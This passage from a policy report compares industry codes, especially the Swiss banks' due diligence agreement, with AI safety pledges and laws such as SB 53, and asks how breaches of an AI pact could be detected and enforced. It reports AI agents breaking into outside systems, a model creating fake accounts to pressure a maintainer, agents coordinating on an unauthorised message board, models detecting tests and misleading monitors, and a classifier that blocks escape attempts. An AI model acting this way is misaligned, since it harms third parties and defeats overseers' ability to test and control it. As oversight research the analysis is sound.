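| INPO | Inspectors from the institute and other utilities | Standing among peers, cheaper insurance, and in serious cases the right to operate | Grades for every site, but no grade of 5 after the late 1980s | Large improvement, with a strict regulator also at work |
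| British medicines code | PMCPA staff, then an appeal board with an independent majority | Charges, bad publicity, membership | 69 to 85 cases a year with a breach for 2022–2024; one suspension in 2023 | Unknown |
| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers, a joint committee with unions, then arbitrators | For factories, their orders; for brands, an arbitration award | Two arbitrations, both settled | About 85% of the original hazards fixed in five years |

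Judging by the table, penalties seem to work. The code that relied on the companies' own assurances did worst on pollution, while large improvements followed where an offender could lose its insurance or its customers. King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO and similarly suggested that a code may need explicit sanctions from informed outsiders.

Four cases cannot prove that stronger penalties make industry codes more effective, because the cases differ in too many other ways. INPO had stronger penalties than Responsible Care, but it also had far fewer members, less competition between them and a regulator that could close a plant. Any of these might explain its better record. The measures of success also differ, since a repaired fire door is easier to count than an accident that did not happen. The cases were also chosen for their contrast, so they cannot show how often such codes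 succeed, and many other codes have disappeared without anyone studying them.

The cases are better at disproving general claims than at proving them. The PMCPA's rulings against AstraZeneca, GSK and Pfizer show that an industry-funded body sometimes rules against its largest members. Responsible Care shows that a famous code backed by leaders across its industry can fail to make members improve faster than their rivals. Peach Bottom shows that good inspectors are not enough if managers can ignore them.

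Two comparisons within a single industry are more reliable, because more of the other conditions stay the same. The chemical industry added outside auditors to its code without any measurable effect on pollution or accidents. In Bangladesh, clothing brands that faced binding arbitration and those that did not both got most of their factories repaired. Neither result means that enforcement is useless, because the chemical auditors checked procedures and their reports did not lead to a penalty for high emissions, while both groups of clothing brands could take away a factory's orders. The repairs in Bangladesh seem to have depended on the threat of a loss that the factory owner could not afford, whichever contract it came from.

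## Whether private codes became law

If a government turns a private code into law, companies that never signed it must follow it too, and members can no longer escape it by resigning. This can happen in three ways, which differ in what happens to the private body.

A law can replace a private code. In 1998, European carmakers promised the European Commission that their new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and in 2009 the EU set a binding limit with fines for exceeding it.

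A statute can also copy a code's rules. Courts or officials then enforce the statute, while the private body may go on enforcing the code. Or a regulator can adopt the code by reference, ordering companies to follow the private text rather than rules the regulator wrote itself. Breaking the code then also breaks the regulator's order, but the industry still drafts the rules and can fine its members.

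The Swiss banks' agreement has been through the second and third of these without ever being replaced.

### The criminal law of 1990

In June 1989, the Swiss government asked parliament to create two new offences (Swiss Federal Council, *Botschaft über die Änderung des Schweizerischen Strafgesetzbuches*, 1989). Article 305bis of the Criminal Code would punish money laundering itself. Article 305ter would punish people who handle other people's money for a living and fail to establish, with the care the circumstances require, who its beneficial owner is. The second offence would carry a maximum penalty of a year in prison.

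Under Article 305ter, a prosecutor does not have to show that the money came from a crime. The government compared the offence to crossing a solid line on the road, which is punishable whether or not anyone gets hurt. Most of its expert committee had preferred to punish negligent laundering, but prosecutors would then have had to prove in every case that the money came from a crime. A law on AI testing could likewise punish a developer for skipping a test, without requiring proof that its model had harmed anyone.

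The new offence had to specify a precise duty, and the banks had already written one in their agreement. The government took the term "beneficial owner", which was not established in Swiss civil law, from Article 3 of the 1987 version. It said that criminal courts should interpret the new article by consulting the agreement and the decisions of its Supervisory Board, which the bankers' own association appoints.

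The government credited the agreement as a quick remedy in a crisis, but it did not think a private code could substitute for criminal law. The board could not call on other authorities for help, so it depended on auditors and on complaints from the public. It looked at cases from the profession's point of view, and the public had no control over its rules or procedure. Large parts of the financial sector outside banking had no comparable rules.

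The banks had also loosened their code once the Chiasso scandal had passed. The 1977 version forbade them to accept money that was recognisably criminal, and the parties deleted this ban in 1982. When the central bank withdrew in 1987, the new preamble no longer mentioned fighting economic crime and was mainly about the banks' reputation. These changes are some of the best evidence for the sceptical view of pacts. Deleting the ban did less damage than it might have, because the state's banking supervisor still forbade banks to take part in their customers' illegal business.

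Both articles came into force on 1 August 1990, 13 years after the agreement.

### The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1998

Article 305ter covered everyone who handled other people's money professionally, but only the banks had detailed rules for complying with it. The government had hoped that other professions would write their own. Those professions acted more slowly than the government expected, according to the law firm Secretan Troyanov's *Recent Developments in the Prevention of Money Laundering in Switzerland* (1998).

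Members of parliament had already proposed remedies. In the November 1988 motion *Geldwäscherei*, Grendelmeier (1988) asked for legal rules based on the agreement's principles to cover every public and private institution that took cash from the public, including the post office. The Social Democrats wanted to turn the agreement itself into federal law.

Work on a law began only in July 1992, when Switzerland was preparing to join the European Economic Area and had to match a European directive on money laundering. Ministers agreed to continue this work even if the country did not join. Voters rejected membership that December, and officials finished a draft in March 1993.

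According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zum Bundesgesetz zur Bekämpfung der Geldwäscherei im Finanzsektor* (1996), the draft law closely followed the duties in the 1992 version of the banks' own agreement, but it left enforcement to state authorities alone and set penalties for breaches. In the 1994 consultation, most cantons, the Social Democrats and the trade unions supported the draft, while the Swiss Bankers Association, the lawyers, the trustees and the centre-right parties opposed it. The professional bodies complained that it would add another layer to the criminal law, the banking supervisor's guidelines and the banks' agreement.

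The government concluded that the draft could not pass and rebuilt it around self-regulation. Each profession could set up a body to supervise its members and punish breaches. The government named the bankers' system as the model, saying it had worked well for about twenty years. It also removed the draft's penalties for careless checks, leaving punishment to the private bodies, or to the criminal courts if the conduct was an offence. So the code supplied much of the law's content, but it also gave the industry an argument for a milder law.

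The industry lost on one important point, the duty to report suspicious customers. Banks had been allowed to report them to the authorities since 1994, and the new law would oblige them to. Most of the experts at the government's hearing objected that this would turn financial firms into police and endanger bank secrecy. The government insisted, as it thought it would be hard to explain abroad why Switzerland was one of only three of the 27 members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), with Canada and Turkey, that had no such duty.

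The Anti-Money Laundering Act came into force on 1 April 1998. By 9 July, the new reporting office had received 35 reports and passed 22 to prosecutors. Firms that no state authority had supervised before got two years to join a self-regulatory body or submit to direct state control. Secretan Troyanov expected little change for the banks, which had followed similar rules since 1977. The Act's highest ordinary fine was 200,000 francs, far below the maximum fine under the banks' private code.

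### The agreement inside a state ordinance

The third step went further than copying. Article 35 of the *Ordinance of the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority* applies the agreement's provisions to banks and securities firms when they identify customers, the people who control them and the owners of the money. Other articles do the same for fund companies. Insurers must follow a rulebook from their industry's self-regulatory body.

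The ordinance names the version of 13 June 2018. If it referred only to "the agreement", the banks could change state law by amending their contract. A deletion like the one in 1982 would now leave the legal duty unchanged until the regulator updated its reference. In May 2026, FINMA (2026) proposed updating the reference so that the revised ordinance and the revised agreement would both take effect on 1 January 2027.

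It is less clear how much of the agreement has become law. The Swiss Bankers Association treats Articles 1 to 57, which contain all the rules of conduct, as having the same status as an ordinance. But Article 35 mentions only identification, so on its wording, the agreement's bans on helping with capital flight and tax evasion are still binding only by contract.

The part of the agreement from Article 58 onwards, which covers audits, investigations and fines, is certainly still private. The Supervisory Board rules only on the agreement, not on state law, and its investigators may not give even a preliminary view on whether a bank has breached FINMA's ordinance.

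One breach can therefore lead to three proceedings. Suppose an employee deliberately opens an account for a shell company without finding out who owns the money.

1. **The private board** can fine the bank up to 10 million francs.
2. **FINMA** can treat the same facts as a breach of its ordinance and, in an extreme case, withdraw the bank's licence.
3. **A prosecutor** can charge the employee under Article 305ter.

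The board must consider other authorities' penalties, which gives the bank some protection against being punished in full twice. The agreement also allows the Swiss Bankers Association to change or cancel the private penalties on its own if new laws lead to excessive multiple punishment. If parliament gave FINMA the power to fine banks, the association might abolish its own fines.

The private fines fill a gap in FINMA's powers, and the banks benefit from having people who know how accounts are opened draft the rules. A standards body for AI developers could have the same relationship with a regulator, provided the regulator approved each version of the body's rules.

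### Scandal, foreign pressure or success

The Swiss government had not planned the Criminal Code articles of 1990 in its programme for 1987 to 1991, but brought them forward as urgent because two scandals had shown that drug money was passing through Switzerland. In the first, the "Pizza Connection", the money came partly from heroin sold through American pizzerias. The second, the "Lebanon Connection", centred on the Magharian brothers. In November 1986, police at Los Angeles airport found $2 million in three suitcases meant for them. The justice minister, Elisabeth Kopp, had to resign over the Lebanon Connection. The Swiss Federal Council wrote that the details of such cases mattered less than the lasting harm they could do to the country's reputation.

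American attacks on Swiss bank secrecy predate these affairs. Giddey (2020), in *The institutionalization of the fight against white-collar crime in Switzerland, 1970-1990*, traces them back to the late 1950s. He also finds that the banks, facing competition from newer offshore centres, worked with the authorities to some extent to improve the handling of financial crime. That competition gave them a commercial reason to want some kinds of law.

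Foreign pressure did more in the 1990s. It started the work on the 1998 Act, kept that work going after the hostile consultation and forced the reporting duty through. The campaign group Public Eye argues in *Anti-money laundering* that Switzerland acts only under pressure, and cites a former head of the reporting office who thought the country did "only the bare minimum". Public Eye chose episodes that suit its case, but the government's own explanations of the 1990 and 1998 laws largely support it.

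The code's success explains the content of these laws better than their timing. Legislators copied its definitions because banks already used them and auditors knew how to check them. Other countries also borrowed from the code. A Council of Europe recommendation of 1980 drew on it, and Switzerland brought its experience of identifying customers to the FATF. Some of the foreign pressure of the 1990s was therefore pressure to apply practices begun by Swiss banks to the whole financial sector.

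### AI promises that have become duties

AI developers' promises became law much faster. They promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California made this a legal duty 16 months later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they protect unreleased model weights and whether they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it, as companies had promised to do in the 2023 commitments. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

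SB 53 copies the voluntary system and adds legal force. The developer still writes its own framework and chooses its own risk thresholds, but it is now illegal for it to make a false statement about whether it has complied. It may loosen the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a promise to pause training would be binding only until the developer removed it.

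New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

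The EU worked in the opposite order, passing its AI Act in 2024 before independent experts drafted a code of practice to spell out what the Act's general duties mean. The experts took comments from developers and others and finished the code in July 2025. A developer can sign it and use it to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that stays out of an ordinary pact isn't bound by its rules, but Meta and xAI must still obey the Act and show compliance some other way where they haven't signed.

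| | Who is covered | What they must publish or report | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the main duties for those with revenue above $500 million | A framework and a report on each new frontier model; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | A framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
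| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in California and New York | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with the strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Under the code, a framework and a report on each model, both sent to the EU's AI Office; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the code, outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |

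The fines differ far more than the duties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million.

Other promises have not become legal duties anywhere in the United States. Companies promised in Seoul to hold back models that exceed their risk thresholds, but the state laws enforce this only to the extent that a company's own framework repeats it. No federal law requires the internal safety teams, auditors and board committees promised in the White House Accord, though the Illinois audits will partly overlap with these measures.

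Australia may go further. On 10 November 2026, its government announced plans for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists what developers would have to do to operate in the country:

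- keep security controls in place during development and deployment
- take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- comply with standards as the government updates them

These are plans, with no bill, penalty amounts or date for legislation. A government-commissioned review also raised the idea of a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. The government accepted the review's recommendations, but here the review recommended only examining a change in the criminal law, so the offence may never be created.

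### Whether pledges prepare the ground for law

The text of SB 53 is the best evidence that pledges help to produce law. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. California then required the practice. Lawmakers did not have to invent a new kind of document, and the companies could not easily argue that it was impossible to write.

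Companies are also less likely to oppose a legal duty they already meet, because complying takes little extra work. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and others were already doing. The law also helps such companies by making less careful rivals do the same. Swiss banks were in a similar position in 1998, when the new Act required their competitors outside banking to do much of what the banks had done for two decades.

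But the dates limit how much of this legislation the pledges can explain. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the first White House commitments, although lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later. EU governments gave final approval to the Act on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed in Seoul. California legislators introduced SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in February 2024. Legislators were therefore already at work, and the pledges mostly gave them commitments to copy into law.

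Lawmakers find it easiest to require what companies already do, so a law that copies a voluntary pledge may copy its weaknesses too. SB 53, like the Seoul commitments, lets each developer set its own risk thresholds. In Switzerland, the most important new duty of 1998 was to report suspicious customers. The banks had not included this duty in their own code, and it took foreign pressure to introduce it.

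### Whether pledges delay law

The theory that companies restrain themselves just enough to prevent a stricter law is plausible but hard to confirm from the dates. The Social Democrats asked in 1988 for the Swiss agreement to become federal law, and a law close to it took effect almost ten years later. Without the agreement, the scandals of the 1980s might have produced a full law sooner, or parliament might have taken even longer because it had no tested rules to copy.

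Comparison with other countries gives mixed evidence on whether the agreement delayed legislation. The United States made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, only four years before Switzerland, so the agreement does not seem to have delayed the criminal law much. But Switzerland was among the last FATF members to impose a duty to report suspicious customers. This is consistent with a code delaying law on the matters it leaves out, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the banks fought hardest against the duty they disliked most and would have done so without a code.

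Even this comparison is impossible for AI, because the same few companies made their promises to the whole world. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all passed laws while the promises were in force, but Congress did not, so the promises alone cannot explain the difference. They may still have helped opponents of regulation in Washington, where the speaker of the House praised the White House Accord while resisting new rules.

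A pledge could also weaken a law rather than delay it. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the law he signed a year later did not require them. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was. The companies' lobbying probably mattered too. Only a record of the negotiations could show whether their promises convinced legislators that audits were unnecessary.

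The order of events can also mislead because scandals produce both codes and laws. Chiasso led to the agreement, and later scandals led to the law of 1990. A new scandal was needed each time, though someone who looked only at the dates might conclude that the code grew into a law. Australia shows the same pattern. In December 2025, it set aside earlier plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI, although developers' promises had been in place for more than two years. It changed course after it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had got into a government health portal.

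Records of how a law was drafted are better evidence of a private code's influence than the dates of the code and the law. Records of the 1994 Swiss consultation show which parts of the draft the bankers opposed, what they argued and what the government later removed. Similar records for the AI laws, such as companies' letters to legislators and successive drafts of the bills, could show whether developers cited their own pledges as a reason not to pass a law or as a model for one.

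## Whether breaches of an AI safety pact could be detected

Whether a contract or a statute sets the rules, somebody has to find out when a developer breaks them. The Swiss banks' board can detect breaches fairly easily. If an audit firm opens a customer's file and finds no copy of a passport and no signed Form A, the bank has broken the agreement. Another auditor would reach the same conclusion from the same file, and neither would need to know whether the customer was a criminal.

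A claim that an AI model is safe is much harder to judge, because it concerns what the model will do later, for users its developer doesn't know. Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models "do not pose a significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. If a pact fined developers for making such claims falsely, its sanctions body would have to decide how large a risk is significant, and then estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Waiting to see whether a disaster occurred would not help much, because a model with a one-in-twenty chance of causing one within a year would cause none 95% of the time, and its developer would appear to have been right.

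### Sorting duties by the evidence they need

The table sorts some duties that an AI pact might contain by the evidence that would settle a dispute about them.

| Evidence needed | Examples of duties | How a developer might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Publish a safety framework; report an incident within a deadline | Publish a vague framework; argue about when the deadline began to run |
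| Access to models, logs and staff | Run a given test before release; keep a safety filter switched on | Test a different version of the model; keep no logs |
| No agreed measure exists | Keep risk acceptable | Choose favourable tests and a convenient meaning of "acceptable" |

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, and the date on an email shows whether the developer reported an incident in time. These duties still need careful wording, since Wang and colleagues' scorers disagreed with each other over the 2023 commitments.

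If a pact requires a certain test before release, a developer's statement that it ran the test proves little. The developer may have tested an early version and then trained the model further, or run the test several times and reported the best result. An auditor would need to see every result, along with the version tested and the date, and would ideally repeat the test on the model that customers use.

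A lapse at Anthropic shows why auditors would need to check more than a company's policies. In May 2025, Anthropic began to release models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chatted with the models and rated their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without the filters. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. An auditor would have found nothing wrong in the policies, but might have noticed that there were no logs after asking for them. Outsiders know about the lapse because Anthropic described it in its own risk report.

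If the pact requires developers to keep risk acceptable, even full access might not settle whether one had breached it. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that test results carry uncertainty that nobody reports. Two honest experts could disagree about the same results, and a developer facing a large fine would hire the one who took its side.

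The people who draft a pact can often replace a vague duty with one that an auditor can check. For example, developers could replace a promise to keep biological risk acceptable with a promise to test the final version of each model on 200 agreed laboratory questions, and to add safeguards before release if it answers more than 120 correctly. The sanctions body could then fine a developer that released a model scoring 130 without adding safeguards. It could enforce this rule only because it would not have to decide whether the model was safe. The threshold might be wrong, though, and a model that scored 110 might still help a competent terrorist.

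### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

The incidents in 2026 in which developers' models broke into outside systems are the best evidence of how long outsiders take to learn that something has gone wrong inside a developer. No pact with penalties covered those developers.

The break-in at Hugging Face became public fairly quickly. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, and outside investigators later examined events from 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that took part. OpenAI published its technical findings on 26 August, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

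OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company began to review about 141,000 test runs on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. In each, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

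That search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It disclosed the fourth case on 9 September. A pact that only required developers to report the incidents they knew about would favour those that searched less, because they would have fewer incidents to report.

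The Medicare case took longer to reach the victim, and for part of that time OpenAI already knew about it. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

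- **By 12 August**, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of runs.
- **On 10 September**, it emailed the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.
- **On 11 September**, the agency's staff first saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **Nine days after the email**, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

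The government then made the case public (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 24 September). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was less serious but involved a similar delay. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never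 forwarded to them.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

| Incident | Event | Notice to the victim | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's fourth break-in | January | By 9 September | At least six months |
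| Claude's other three break-ins | April or later | 27 July | Up to about four months |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September | 83 days |
| Claude's false murder tip | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |

Anthropic or OpenAI found every incident in the table by reviewing its own records, and there is no sign that a victim reported any of them. Both companies deserve credit for that, but it also means that a developer willing to hide an incident would often have succeeded. Any incident that a developer did hide is missing from the table.

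An outside tester can also find problems by running the models itself. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, identified an incident during its own security tests in July, without having to wait for the developer, Anthropic, to search its files. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

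The Medicare dates show why a reporting rule must specify when the deadline starts to run. Under a pact with a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have been 80 days late counting from the breach, but perhaps only 26 days late counting from its discovery. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives developers a reason not to look for breaches, so the pact would also have to require regular searches. It should also name a person at the sanctions body to receive reports, so that an urgent warning does not sit in a public inbox.

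A developer's first account may also be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic judged that the three break-ins by its models were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. By September, it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that their targets were real. A sanctions body could demand the basic facts within days, but it should wait for a fuller investigation before deciding who was at fault.

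### What an outside auditor would need

The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and SAFA plans to set rules for certifying them. Whether these auditors find anything will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on who pays them.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Audits before release did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that it had seen no warning of misconduct this serious in its own audits, because it had never given a model a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

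The most detailed outside work so far has been on incidents. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied how OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, but did not set out to determine whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

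An auditor who saw only models on sale would have missed the cause of that incident. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. The Decoder reports that, to investigate such a case thoroughly, METR wants to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues note that the access companies grant today usually comes with a non-disclosure agreement.

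Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own break-ins is more generous than that. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but a company that disliked the early findings could refuse an extension. Under a pact, the sanctions body could decide whether to extend the investigation instead of the company.

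The auditor must also be free to publish bad news. A developer has good reason to redact some details, such as an unrepaired weakness in someone else's website. OpenAI had the right to redact the METR report, but the investigators stated that, except where they said otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A pact could require such a statement, so that readers would at least know when a redaction had removed something important. It could also give the sanctions body the full text.

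An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient if it wants that company's business next year. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they checked cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much changing who paid the auditors mattered by itself.

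Members of an AI pact could pay into a similar fund, and the sanctions body could choose the auditors and decide whether to renew their contracts. Under the Accord, by contrast, each developer hires its own auditors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, though, because few organisations can audit a frontier model.

### When a model recognises the test

Even an independent auditor with full access could get a misleading result, because models now often recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often recognise tests too. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*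 (2026) explains that a model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect.

Certificates based on test results are weaker if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 100 when it thinks the task is real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would almost certainly catch it. If it suspects 96% of the tests, only the other 40 show its normal behaviour, and the chance that it passes all 1,000 is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. In that case, the developer would receive a clean certificate for a model that would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million real tasks.

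The example is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The institute's figure therefore does not show that 96% of the results were wrong. But a sanctions body cannot easily tell which models change their behaviour when they suspect a test.

Models also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for a test. During its break-in, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation while it published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the similar incident at the UK institute. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked people even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

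A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model might argue that the model's failures in a test do not count if it suspected the test was a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

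Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A pact's rules could count a failed test against the developer regardless of such mentions, and treat a passed test as only weak evidence of safety. A certificate could also state which version of the model the auditor tested and how often its reasoning mentioned a simulation.

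Monitoring models in ordinary use avoids part of the problem, and OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as testing them. But UK AISI found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A common method is to have one AI model read another's actions and reasoning. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors of this kind on the 2026 break-ins, they missed the one by Mythos 5, because its reasoning that nothing was real misled the monitor too. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

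### Enforcing rules without a measure of safety

Supporters can accept all this and still argue that a pact need not measure safety. A sanctions body could punish a developer for skipping a precaution whether or not it led to harm, as with the Swiss offence of failing to identify who owns the money.

The incidents suggest precautions that auditors could verify. Anthropic admitted that carefully checking every route to the internet before its security tests would have helped reveal the open connection. An auditor could confirm from records that somebody had made those checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, built after the incidents, that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. A pact could require every member to run such a system and let auditors try to trigger it.

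Outside auditors certified chemical companies' procedures without any measurable effect on pollution or accidents, which is a warning for an AI pact. Closing an internet connection is a better precaution than a well-documented system for setting targets, because it directly prevents one kind of accident. But if developers knew that the sanctions body could only punish missing precautions, they might focus on the required precautions and neglect dangers that nobody had thought to write down.

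Employees can reveal some of what auditors miss, because they are there all year and know whether a manager cut a test short or ignored a warning. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. A pact could forbid such terms and let any employee report a breach directly to the sanctions body. It would have to protect employees who report by contract, because California's protections for AI whistleblowers cover reports to public authorities and within the company, but may not cover reports to a private body. Even with that protection, members of a small team might easily guess who had made a report.

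The duty to report incidents is the easiest of these to judge, but only once somebody knows that an incident happened. Suppose that a developer finds a break-in that outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering, and that publicity would cost it $20 million. Reporting the break-in would cost the full $20 million, while hiding it would carry a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million plus a fine. The fine would therefore have to exceed $180 million for reporting to be cheaper. If the sanctions body kept prompt reports out of the press for a while, and reporting therefore cost only $5 million, a fine of just over $30 million would be enough. A victim such as a hospital or government agency would still have to hear at once, because it cannot repair a weakness it does not know about.

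## What legal force a pact among AI developers would have

A $180 million fine for hiding a break-in would not deter a developer if no court would make it pay. A private body cannot seize money, so it ultimately depends on courts to enforce its rulings. The pact must also be lawful, because an agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. US law matters most because the three companies planning SAFA are all American.

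### Fines written into a contract

US courts do not enforce a contract term that is meant to punish. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, the parties may fix the damages for a breach in advance, but the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss would be to prove. Courts enforce a reasonable sum as "liquidated damages". They call an unreasonably large sum a penalty and refuse to enforce it, so the injured party must prove its actual loss.

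Courts reason that contract law exists to compensate people and that punishment is a matter for the state. If a supplier can make more money by breaking a contract, even after paying for all the damage, courts see little reason to stop it.

This rule is a serious problem for a safety pact. Only the other members' losses count, but an unsafe model mostly endangers the public, who have not signed the pact. If a developer skips a test and no accident follows, the other members may have lost very little. When breaches are hard to detect, deterrence can also require a very large fine, such as the $900 million in the earlier example. Nobody's loss comes to that much, and a judge who saw how the members had calculated the figure would have good evidence that it was a penalty.

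Some judges have doubted the rule while applying it. In *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), the federal appeals judge Richard Posner pointed out that large companies can look after themselves, and that a company may accept a penalty clause to show that it will keep its word. AI developers might want such a clause for the same reason. Posner still struck down the clause because Illinois law required him to.

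Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, the parties to a contract may choose the amount of a penalty, and the party in breach owes it even if the breach caused no loss. A judge must reduce an excessive penalty, and the parties cannot waive this protection. The Swiss banks' association can therefore fine a bank for a missing form without showing that its absence harmed anyone. An American association that relied on an ordinary contract clause would have to explain what loss the missing form had caused it.

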